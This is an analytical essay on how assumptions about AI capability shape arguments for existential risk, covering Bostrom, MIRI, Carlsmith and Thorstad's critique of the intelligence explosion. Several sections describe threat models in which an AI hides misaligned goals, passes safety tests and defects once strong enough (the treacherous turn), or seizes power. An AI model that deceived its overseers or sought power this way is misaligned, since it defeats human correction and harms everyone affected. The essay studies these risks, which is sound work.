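# Weak and Strong Assumptions About AI Capabilities in Arguments About AI Risk

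## What a capability premise does in an argument about AI risk

Every argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe starts from an assumption about what AI systems will be able to do, called its capability premise. People who worry about AI disagree about how strong this premise must be. In *Superintelligence* (2014), which set the terms for much of the debate, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than any human could take control of the world. Other writers think that AI systems no better than skilled professionals would be dangerous enough if they worked fast and in very large numbers. Others worry about a few specific abilities, such as hacking or persuasion, in systems that may be unremarkable at everything else.

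Arguments about AI risk usually concern an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both extinction and permanent disempowerment would count. In the second case, people may survive but lose control over the future for good.

A modest capability premise is easier to believe than an ambitious one, but it leaves more for the rest of the argument to explain, namely how AI with only modest capabilities could bring about such an extreme outcome.

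### The common form of the arguments

Most of the arguments share a skeleton:

1. AI systems will have certain capabilities.
2. Some of these systems will have harmful goals, or people with harmful goals will use them.
3. The systems or their users will have the opportunity to act.
4. Human attempts to correct or stop them will fail.
5. A catastrophe will follow.

Authors break the argument for AI risk down in different ways. In one version from AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, some advanced systems will pursue goals, those goals may tend to be bad, and the systems will be powerful enough to achieve them despite human opposition. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, organise the case around four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that could end in catastrophe, and why anyone would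 build and deploy such systems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses six premises. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, use two, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity.

Step 2 has two branches, which require different assumptions about capability in step 1. In the first, the AI itself has misaligned goals, roughly meaning goals that humans did not intend or would find undesirable. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical review, notes that this scenario typically assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as versatile as a human) or even superintelligence. In the second, people misuse AI, for instance to create a new and highly lethal pathogen. The human user supplies the goal and probably much of the planning, so the AI may need to be good at only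 a few things.

The steps form a chain, so a failure at any one of them prevents the catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues describe four layers of protection, any one of which would be enough for humanity to survive: science might stall before AI becomes powerful enough, humanity might ban the research, powerful systems might have goals that keep them from destroying anyone, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. To estimate the probability of doom, they ask how likely each layer is to hold if the earlier ones have failed.

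The capability premise affects every later step because each estimate depends on the earlier failures. For example, we can't judge whether oversight will fail without specifying what system people are overseeing. Cappelen and colleagues point out that arbitrarily powerful systems would need arbitrarily reliable safety mechanisms, while a system at the level of a competent engineer presumably would not.

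Some capability premises name an effect instead of a level of ability. Cappelen and colleagues use "extremely powerful" to mean having the kind of capabilities that it takes to threaten humanity's survival. Leonard Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* begins similarly, with the claim that it is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100. This wording makes the next steps easier, because it settles ability by definition and leaves only motive, opportunity and failed correction to be argued. But it also puts the dispute about how much intelligence would be needed inside the premise, where a reader can easily miss it. Cappelen and colleagues do address that dispute, describing two routes that would each make their premise true. In one, AI systems improve AI systems until superintelligence results. In the other, millions of human-level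 AIs are in control of large parts of the economy and of weapons systems.

### What capability consists of

"Capability" covers at least five things that can vary separately: how well a system does a given task, how many kinds of task it can do, how fast it works, how many copies of it run, and how well the copies coordinate.

Expert-level skill means performing a task about as well as a skilled human professional. Throughput is the total work done per unit of time, or the speed of each copy of an AI system multiplied by the number of copies. So 100,000 copies that each work ten times as fast as a person have the throughput of a million people, but no copy is more skilled as a result. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. This definition requires very high skill and breadth but doesn't specify the number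 of copies.

Writers can weaken a premise on one of these dimensions while strengthening it on another. Carlsmith's premise concerns systems that outperform the best humans on some set of power-granting tasks, such as scientific research or political strategy. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) pairs this premise with the claim that some systems will perform many important tasks at or above human level. The second claim requires less skill, since systems need only match humans rather than beat the best of them, but arguably slightly more breadth, since it covers "many" tasks rather than "some set".

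Throughput doesn't distinguish between speed and numbers. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of one of Bostrom's chapters for an online reading group, notes that extra copies help only where a task splits into parts that can run in parallel. They also bring communication costs, and no number of them makes a single unit think faster. In the summary's example, a person who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, whereas ten people searching side by side, with the same total throughput, would be only a bit faster than one. Speed therefore looks more useful than numbers, though a group whose members know different things may partly make up for the disadvantage.

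An argument that a large population of AIs could seize power needs a separate assumption that they would coordinate. Bales and colleagues use "supernumerosity" for the possibility that cheap copying produces a huge population of capable AIs, and they say that such a population might seize substantial power *if* its members cooperated. There is some reason to expect cooperation, since copies of one system could start out with the same goals. But it doesn't follow from the population's size or throughput, because a million copies would have the same throughput whether they shared a plan or worked at cross purposes.

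Splitting capability up like this also helps answer an old objection, that intelligence is not one quantity, so it makes no sense to say a machine has "more" of it than humans. Bales and colleagues reply that the power-seeking argument depends on whether systems are highly capable at tasks that are useful for gaining power, not on a unified notion of general intelligence. They suggest the label "supercapability" for high capability at such tasks. Cappelen and colleagues mention another reply, which they take from Bostrom, that a being with ordinary human thoughts that ran a trillion times faster would be superintelligent in a clear sense.

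### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice can't, much as humans can do things that other animals can't.

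Each form is especially good at different tasks, so the three differ in what Bostrom calls direct reach. He thinks each could eventually build the others, which would give all three the same indirect reach.

Collective superintelligence is hard to separate cleanly from human-level AI. Bostrom's definition requires the whole system to vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Suppose that ten million copies of an AI have expert-level skill in every profession, run at ten times human speed and share whatever they learn. No single copy is a genius, but if the population as a whole would far outperform every existing company, government and research field, it meets Bostrom's definition. In that case, someone who meant to assume only human-level AI has also assumed a superintelligence.

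Members of the reading group also noted that humanity as a whole is already far more capable than any individual, as are Walmart and South Korea in their own ways, yet Bostrom's book is not about them. One participant suspected that the threshold for collectives was relative and would rise as organisations improved, and doubted that such a threshold could play an interesting part in the argument. That doubt seems fair. Most of the confusion goes away if "superintelligence" is reserved for single systems and claims about a population of systems are stated in terms of throughput and coordination.

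### Logical strength

One premise is weaker than another if the other implies it and the implication doesn't run both ways. "Superintelligent AI will exist by 2100" implies "AI of at least expert level will exist by 2100", and the reverse does not hold. Every possible future in which the stronger claim is true is also one in which the weaker claim is true, and the weaker claim may be true in further futures besides. In symbols, with *S* for the stronger premise and *W* for the weaker:

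P(*W*) = P(*S*) + P(*W* and not *S*)

The last term can't be negative, so *W* is at least as probable as *S*. No evidence about AI could reverse that order.

A later date also makes for a weaker premise when the capability is the same. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) restates Carlsmith's argument as one about what will happen by 2070. Dung's deadline is 2100. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, as Svarc stresses in *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on their paper. An objection that would be serious over decades, such as a shortage of training data, is much less serious over millennia.

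But a premise can sound more modest than another without being weaker in this sense. "Millions of expert-level AIs will be running" sounds less like science fiction than "a superintelligence will exist". A single superintelligent system that filled one enormous computer would make the superintelligence claim true and the claim about millions false. Such a system might soon copy itself, but that is a further assumption. Without it, neither claim implies the other, and logic alone can't rank their probabilities. The claim that at least one of them will come true is weaker than both, which is part of the appeal of premises that name an effect.

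### An illustrative calculation

Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that superintelligence arrives, and a 0.5 probability of catastrophe if it does. Suppose also that there is a 0.8 probability that AI reaches at least expert level, and a 0.05 probability of catastrophe if it reaches expert level but not superintelligence. These numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. For simplicity, assume that AI below expert level causes no catastrophe.

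| What AI reaches | Probability | Probability of catastrophe in that case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.150 |
| Expert level without superintelligence | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Less than expert level | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.175 |

The 0.5 in the second row is what remains of the 0.8 after subtracting the 0.3 for superintelligence.

An argument that starts from superintelligence has a premise with a probability of 0.3 and a next step with a probability of 0.5. Starting from "at least expert level" instead raises the premise's probability to 0.8 but makes the next step harder to defend, lowering its probability to about 0.22 (0.175 divided by 0.8).

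The 0.22 is a weighted average. Of the futures with at least expert-level AI, 37.5 percent contain superintelligence and carry a 0.5 chance of catastrophe, and the other 62.5 percent carry a 0.05 chance. The total risk in the example is 0.175 whichever premise an author chooses. The choice affects which step an opponent will attack and how much of the risk the argument covers. An argument that assumes superintelligence covers 0.15, and one that assumes at least expert-level AI covers all 0.175.

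In this example the weaker premise adds little, since six-sevenths of the danger still comes from superintelligence. It matters more to a reader who doubts that superintelligence will come. If that reader lowers the probability of superintelligence from 0.3 to 0.05 and leaves the other three inputs alone, the total drops to 0.0625, and 60 percent of that comes from AI that never gets past expert level. Such a reader has good reason to care whether 0.05 is also the right number for the branch without superintelligence.

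Some authors instead suppose the strongest premise they can. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) stipulates agents capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation, to avoid forecasting what AI will be able to do. It then considers the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. The paper takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true or whether such agents are realistic, and it separates the hypothesis from a "quantitative version", which would estimate how much optimisation it takes to cause extinction. In the table, the hypothesis concerns the third column for an extreme version of the top row. It can't yield a probability of extinction without an estimate of how likely such agents are, and it has no bearing on the row below.

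The difficulty of the next step also depends on more than capability. Many of the arguments rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, so AI systems with all sorts of goals will seek it. Thorstad separates three claims that often go under that name. The first is that having power would help many agents reach their goals, and the second is that many agents would in fact pursue it. The third, which the argument requires, is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad compares power to money, which he finds useful, though he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it. A single superintelligence with such extreme goals might be enough. In a population of expert-level AIs, a great many copies would have to share those goals and act on them together, so the weaker capability premise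 makes this step harder too.

### "At least expert level" and "expert level and no more"

The calculation used two claims that are easy to confuse. Superintelligence would make "AI will be at least as good as human experts" true and "AI will be as good as human experts and no better" false. Only the first claim is therefore guaranteed to be at least as probable as superintelligence. In the example, the second claim had a probability of 0.5, above the 0.3 for superintelligence, but someone who expects human-level AI to become superintelligent almost immediately might give it 0.05.

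This matters when an author argues from a scenario. Suppose an author shows that ten million AIs, each about as capable as a human professional, could overpower humanity. Strictly, the result covers only the second row of the table. To extend it to everything from expert level upwards, the author also has to assume that making the systems more capable would not make them less dangerous.

A stronger system can presumably do whatever a weaker one can, but ability is only the first of the five steps. Goals, opportunity and correction may also change as capability grows, and not necessarily all for the worse. Thorstad argues that crude misunderstandings of human wishes belong mostly to simple systems, and that the range of such errors narrows as systems become more capable and train on more varied material. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether it would give every living human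 tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Müller and Cannon, whom Bales and colleagues discuss, claim more generally that an AI with the richer sort of intelligence that would make it a threat could also reflect on its own goals, and would seek ethical coherence.

The GPT-4o exchange is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. It shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, but not what a far more capable system would do when it acts instead of chatting. Thorstad himself observes that a system bent on disempowering humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans. Bales and colleagues answer Müller and Cannon by noting that many intelligent people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such self-examination. There are other reasons to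 think danger grows with capability. People may hand over more control as systems become more useful, and more powerful systems are harder to oversee.

If Thorstad's trend were strong enough, though, catastrophe could be less likely given superintelligence than given expert-level AI. If the chance of catastrophe given superintelligence were 0.02 instead of 0.5, and everything else in the table stayed the same, the total would fall to 0.031, most of it from expert-level AI. In that case, a reader could infer very little about stronger AI from a sound argument about human-level AI.

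### Two kinds of robustness

Defenders of weak premises sometimes call their arguments more robust, which can mean two different things. A premise is robust if there are few ways for it to be false. "At least expert level" has this advantage over "superintelligence", because it remains true even if progress stops soon after AI matches human professionals. A conclusion is robust if several models with different assumptions all lead to it.

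The biologist Richard Levins gave the classic account of robust conclusions in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He noted that every manageable model of nature contains false simplifications, so a result may come from those simplifications rather than from anything real. He proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models agree, he called the result a robust theorem, and he summarized the idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

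His example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they come to live under a wide range of conditions. One model had two distinct environments, another allowed a continuous range of them, and a third added a simple genetic system that the others lacked. All three supported the claim. Levins contrasted it with the claim that a high natural rate of increase leads to a smaller average population. That result follows from a standard equation for population growth, but adding a term for predation can reverse it. He called this result fragile and said nobody could assert it as a biological fact.

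Philosophers have since argued about how much such agreement proves. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, report broad acceptance that it is not strong evidence by itself. They illustrate this with Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhood segregation, in which simulated residents move around a grid according to who lives near them. If a result holds however far the residents can see, we can infer that it is true of real cities only if there is reason to think that one of those versions of the model is correct. The models also have to be at least partly independent of one another. William Wimsatt warned of "illusory robustness", which arises when people presume independence without good evidence for it.

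Risk arguments with different capability premises resemble Levins's models in some respects. If one argument assumes superintelligence, another assumes many expert-level AIs, and both end in catastrophe, then the conclusion seems not to depend on which premise about capabilities is right. But both arguments usually also assume that the systems will pursue power to a catastrophic degree and that correction will fail. If Thorstad is right that the leading arguments don't establish the first of these assumptions, both arguments lack support for the same premise, and their agreement supports the conclusion less than it appeared to.

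*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) opens with a passage from Charles Sanders Peirce, who wanted philosophical reasoning to be like a cable, whose many slender fibres hold together, and not like a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. A single risk argument is like a chain, and a weaker capability premise strengthens one link because it is easier to defend. Building a cable takes further arguments that don't fail for the same reasons. An argument from misuse serves this purpose better than a second argument about misaligned AI, because the harmful goals in it belong to people, so objections to claims about what goals AI would have don't apply to it.

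## Arguments that assume superintelligence

The best-known argument of this kind is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It starts from the strongest assumption about AI capabilities in the debate, and some of its later steps depend on both how capable AI becomes and how quickly it gets there.

### Bostrom's takeover argument

The sceptical review *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* points out that the book leaves some of its conclusions implicit. Any list of the steps in its argument is therefore partly a reconstruction. The review's list begins with the premises that superintelligence is likely to arrive within decades or centuries, and that some superintelligent agent is then likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

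The link between these premises is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in AI capability driven by AI systems improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s. He noted that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Bostrom calls the passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI a takeoff, which is fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days and moderate if it lasts months or years. He thinks a takeoff would very likely be fast or moderate.

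The speed of takeoff matters because it determines whether rivals can keep up. Suppose the leading AI project is six months ahead of the next one. If takeoff lasts ten years, the runner-up will have a system nearly as good as the leader's throughout. If it lasts a week, the leader will have a superintelligence while everyone else is still working on human-level AI. Bostrom argues that such a system could form a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top.

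The outcome then depends on the system's goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so we can't count on a very intelligent system to be kind. Under instrumental convergence, such a system would have a reason to take power and resources from humans.

Bostrom argues that a system with unwanted goals could pass the tests that developers would presumably run before trusting it with anything important. If it understood its situation, it would behave well while it was weak, because bad behaviour would get it corrected or shut down. It would stop cooperating only once it was strong enough that developers could no longer stop it, a change Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. If safe and scheming systems both pass a safety test 99 percent of the time, a pass doesn't help developers tell which kind they have.

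After a successful turn, nobody can correct the mistake, so developers have to get the system's goals right on the first attempt. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a diagram of the book's reasoning, summarizes chapter 9 as concluding that motivation selection is the only kind of control with any chance of avoiding a takeover. Motivation selection means building a system whose goals are acceptable, rather than confining one whose goals aren't.

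### Bostrom's model of the explosion

Bostrom has a simple formula for the speed of takeoff:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. If the system does the design work itself, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence *I*, then the growth of *I* depends on how recalcitrance changes as the system improves.

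| Recalcitrance as *I* grows | Rate of change | Resulting growth |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to 1/*I* | Proportional to *I*² | Hyperbolic: reaches infinity at a finite date |
| Stays constant | Proportional to *I* | Exponential: doubles at regular intervals |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | Constant | Linear: gains the same amount each year |

Bostrom uses the first row to illustrate an intelligence explosion. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that the system's intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater by month 17.9, and approaches infinity at month 18.

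We can recover these figures, to within rounding, by assuming that human developers working alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, and that the system starts out contributing as much effort as they do. If intelligence *I* starts at 1, reaching any later level takes 18 × log₂(2*I*/(1 + *I*)) months, or 7.5 months for *I* = 2. As *I* grows without limit, the fraction approaches 2, so the time approaches 18 months. Real systems would reach physical limits long before infinity, so the model is useful only for showing how steep growth could become before then.

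### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and "The Problem"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a blunter argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025): if anyone builds superintelligence using something like today's methods and understanding, everyone will die. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded under another name to bring superintelligence about sooner, before he came to regard it as lethal. *The Problem*, a shorter MIRI essay, argues for the same conclusion and reports that the institute's research leadership thinks extinction is more than 90 percent likely without an aggressive policy response soon.

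MIRI defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. It argues that AI will not stop at human level, and that a superintelligence will pursue goals tenaciously. The second claim doesn't depend on AI having anything like human desires. To finish a long, difficult project in a world full of surprises, a system must notice obstacles and find ways round them, and a system that does this reliably is goal-oriented in the sense MIRI means. The chess program Stockfish is a small-scale example, since it changes its plans whenever winning requires it and doesn't ease off, whatever its opponent does.

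The essay then argues that the AI will have the wrong goals. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting a neural network until its behaviour scores well, not by writing goals into it, and many different sets of goals could produce the same behaviour during training. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success and gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste tracked good nutrition until people learned to make junk food. On this view, the old worry about an AI that grants a badly worded wish is almost too optimistic, because it assumes that developers can reliably give an AI a goal.

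A superintelligence with such goals would want resources that humans need, and it would have a reason to stop humans from building a rival. MIRI considers the objection that even a superior agent can gain from trading with a weaker one. Trade would protect humans only while the superintelligence gained more from it than from replacing them, as people replaced horses with cars.

To argue that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Each calendar week would give them 10,000 weeks of thinking time, or about 192 years. MIRI's essay rounds this to two hundred years of scientific progress per week. That overstates the progress, as MIRI concedes in the next paragraphs, because experiments take time and wouldn't speed up as much as thinking. MIRI expects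 the scientists to reduce the delay by planning carefully, simulating what they can, and running faster experiments with very small machines or engineered microbes. None of these imagined scientists is cleverer than the best humans. MIRI thinks a real superintelligence would think better as well as faster, but its minimum case rests on how much thinking the scientists could do.

Yudkowsky and Soares make Bostrom's claim about the first attempt central to their argument. In their book, as quoted in the forum post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, they call the central difficulty "navigating the gap between before and after". People can learn from an AI's failures before the gap, when it can't take over even if it wants to, but after the gap it can take over. MIRI compares testing an AI before the gap to checking whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game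 while they know you are watching.

### Reasons to start from superintelligence

This premise is demanding, but its defenders have several reasons for choosing it. One is that human ability is probably far below the maximum. Evolution has had little time to work on general intelligence, and it faced constraints unrelated to thinking, such as how wide the birth canal can be in an animal that walks upright. An AI developer who wants ten times the computing power can sometimes connect ten times as many chips. MIRI adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. It also points to the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest.

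The Go example also supports the essay's claim that AI vastly outstrips people at a task almost as soon as it can do the task at all. Some of the essay's readers have disputed that claim, but the argument about the ceiling doesn't depend on it. If there is a great deal of room above human level, slow progress will also take AI far beyond that level. The argument doesn't establish how long this would take.

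Developers' plans are another reason to consider superintelligence. MIRI describes the stated goal of the leading companies as AI that can do anything a human can, which falls short of superintelligence. But in July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to steer AI "much smarter than us", and said that it had no solution yet. It disbanded the team ten months later. A company's ambitions are weak evidence that it will succeed, but they do rebut the suggestion that superintelligence is only a philosophical idea that nobody is trying to build.

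Someone who thinks superintelligence unlikely may still want to prepare for it. The philosopher Richard Chappell defends this position in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026). He argues that superintelligence will arrive eventually, that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away, and that a reasonable person should give it at least a 1 percent chance of arriving within five years. If the chance of catastrophe given superintelligence were one half, as in the invented example earlier, that 1 percent would mean a 1 in 200 risk of catastrophe, which is more than most people would accept when boarding an aircraft.

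A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety* objects that superintelligence could arrive in any of a very large number of decades, so the chance for any particular one should start out tiny. That would be a sensible starting estimate for someone who knew nothing about the present decade, but it should rise once we account for the well-funded companies trying to build it. Chappell's argument supports research and caution, but it doesn't support MIRI's 90 percent figure.

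The last reason is that an author who starts from a strong enough premise doesn't have to describe how the takeover would happen. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, makes this point with chess. We know that a human will lose to a modern chess program, even though we can't name a single move the program will make. Russell asks his audience to extend the idea to the whole world. If the AI is good enough at acting in the world, a critic's ability to block any particular plan is little comfort, because the AI can find others.

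The prediction that a chess program will beat a person, however, is based on a vast number of past games. No such record exists for contests over control of the world, and some critics doubt that intelligence brings power there in the same way. The analogy therefore works best as a reply to the demand for a detailed plan of how an AI would win. It shows that we can predict who will win without knowing how, provided that we already have grounds for thinking one side is much stronger at that particular game.

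### Which steps need a sudden jump

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined how the case for working on AI risk had changed since Bostrom's book. He finds that the book combines a focus on alignment (giving AI the goals its developers intend) with the assumption that capabilities will jump suddenly, and that its conclusion that catastrophe is likely depends on both. Growth can be fast without a jump, as when an AI improves tenfold in a year through small weekly steps.

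Adamczewski identifies three steps that depend on the jump. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explained the reasons for two of them in a comment on the essay.

| Step | If capability jumps | If capability grows gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | One system is far ahead of every other AI | Other AIs are nearly as capable and can resist it |
| Treacherous turn | The first system that tries to deceive people is already good at it | Weaker systems try earlier, do it badly and give the problem away |
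| First attempt | Developers have no comparable system to learn from | Developers can learn by trial and error |

The first row is the best supported. A single system can't dominate the world while its rivals are about as strong, unless they cooperate with it. An unusually long lead or very fast growth could also put one system far ahead of its rivals without a jump in capabilities, but then the argument needs a reason to expect that lead.

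The other two rows are less secure. An early failure warns developers, but they still have to understand the warning and act on it. Shah was not satisfied with the reply that people would fix misalignment early on, because the fix might be hard and a system that was "aligned enough" to be useful at low capability would probably stay in use. Another commenter on Adamczewski's essay imagined decades of worsening AI accidents that end in catastrophe despite the warnings. Each accident is followed by bitter political disagreement, with some countries banning the research and others speeding it up in the hope that smarter systems would help.

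The same dispute returned when Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, also quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, objected that they tacitly assume a sharp threshold between AI that is superintelligent and AI that isn't. A reply in the same discussion places the threshold at the point where a takeover could succeed. If several generations of a system have secretly wanted to take over, and each is only slightly more capable than the last, one of them will be the first that could succeed. That one will behave completely differently from its predecessors, despite being barely more capable, because it has an opportunity they lacked.

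This reply rebuts the claim that gradual progress removes the danger of a first attempt, but it relies on the strong assumption that earlier generations were already scheming and nobody noticed. An author who assumes a sudden jump in capabilities can explain the lack of warning by saying that no earlier system was capable of scheming, while one who assumes gradual progress has to explain how many weaker schemers in a row escaped detection. There is still a first critical attempt under gradual progress, but people have much more evidence to use when they make it.

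According to Adamczewski, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace dropped the discontinuity but kept misalignment as the source of the danger. In their scenarios, companies deploy AI systems with slightly wrong goals throughout the economy, and human values gradually lose their influence over what happens. These scenarios depend on a capability gap between AIs and humans, as Shah notes, while a takeover by one system requires a gap between that system and all other AIs. Adamczewski found that Christiano and Grace seemed undecided on whether the result would count as "existential". He also discusses arguments unrelated to alignment, including misuse and war between great powers, and judges that these risks are rarely existential. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) departs further from Bostrom, with a hypothesis in which many smaller AI-driven disruptions weaken society until a modest shock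 causes a collapse.

Carlsmith in effect answers that the core argument never needed a jump. None of his six premises involves an explosion, a discontinuity or a single dominant system. They concern whether people will build capable, power-seeking systems and whether those systems will permanently disempower humanity, which could happen over years and through many systems at once. This describes the general worry fairly, but it doesn't defend Bostrom's version, in which the jump explains why one system would face no effective opposition. An argument without the jump needs another explanation for the lack of effective opposition.

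People can also take the jump seriously without predicting it. One commenter on Adamczewski's essay had the impression that many people who worry about a discontinuity think it less than 50 percent likely but still worth preparing for, as one of several bad scenarios.

### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumptions

Thorstad disputes the first step of the argument. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human-level general intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good reason to expect self-improving systems to then become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. A thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2 percent growth a year, and 20 years even if intelligence doubled every two years.

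He gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Bottlenecks are another reason. If nine-tenths of a process can run arbitrarily fast and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process gets only ten times faster. Chip factories, mines and power stations take time to build. Past growth is also a poor guide to how long growth will last. A model published in 1960 extrapolated world population growth to an infinite population in 2026.

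Thorstad examines two defences of the intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers relies on a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His main evidence is that Alan Turing was only modestly better at design than an average human, yet Turing invented a computer while the average human invents nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, and that it can't show that returns won't diminish over many rounds of improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't invent the computer.

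Bostrom gives more detailed reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, and Thorstad examines them one by one. He finds some plausible but modest. For example, an AI could improve by reading the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that library, and it has improved our abilities only to a limited extent. He thinks others, such as the possibility that one clever software insight produces superintelligence, mostly restate the hope that an intelligence explosion will happen.

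The most serious problem concerns the top row of the table above, in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Bostrom supports this claim with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If AI systems have been doubling in capability at a similar rate while design effort stayed roughly constant, then recalcitrance must have been falling. Thorstad disputes both premises. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 millionfold, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Effort also rose, and by 2014 it took eighteen times as much research to double the capacity of chips as it had in 1971. If recalcitrance has been rising, Bostrom's formula doesn't even yield exponential growth.

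This is a convincing criticism of these two arguments. A single anecdote about Turing can't establish a law, and Moore's law doesn't show what Bostrom needs it to show. Defenders of the idea of an intelligence explosion had already acknowledged part of the gap. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) quotes Anders Sandberg's 2010 remark about the "notable lack of models" of how an explosion could occur.

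The objection is weaker as a reason to think that growth *will* be slow. Chip research became eighteen times less productive, but chips kept improving exponentially because companies kept adding researchers. AI systems that can do research might make it cheaper to keep adding them, so that effort rises along with difficulty. Effort and difficulty are the top and bottom of the fraction in Bostrom's formula, so the outcome would depend on which grew faster. Thorstad would answer that copying an AI doesn't build power stations, and he is right that every such process slows eventually, but the dispute is about whether it slows before or after AI has far surpassed humans.

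### Superintelligence without an explosion

The best reply to Thorstad is that superintelligence could arrive even if his doubts about self-improvement are right. Human researchers could build AI that matches the best experts, then keep improving it until it far exceeds them. MIRI expects feedback loops, but it also notes that AI has overtaken people in many narrow domains "even in the absence of feedback loops", and it expects the same to happen in science and engineering.

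The pattern of growth in AI capabilities may matter little, as chess illustrates. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. He takes this as evidence against explosive growth in intelligence, but those linear gains were still enough for the programs to surpass every human player.

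Whether growth is linear also depends on the scale. In the Elo system, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. If a player's rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore rise exponentially. Neither scale is the true measure of intelligence, but an argument about takeover only requires AI to become good enough to win. Linear growth can achieve that if it continues for long enough.

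Superintelligence may also require less progress than Thorstad's formulation suggests. He disputes a hypothesis about machines that surpass humans by several orders of magnitude, or in Chalmers's version by as much as humans surpass mice. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence specifies no such multiple, so an AI could meet it long before any of Thorstad's limits stopped progress. Even a thousandfold increase over twenty years, which is Thorstad's own example of growth too slow to count as an explosion, would be very fast for the governments that had to respond to it.

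Thorstad commends arguments that don't rely on an intelligence explosion, but he says they face three hurdles that Bostrom's did not. If powerful AI emerges slowly, it is harder to see how one system could dominate, because competitors and governments have time to react. If the systems are less powerful, it is harder to see how they could cause an existential catastrophe. He notes that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fall far short. If the danger is further away, today's safety research may be irrelevant to the systems that pose it, as work on the safety of 1980s expert systems would be irrelevant to deep learning.

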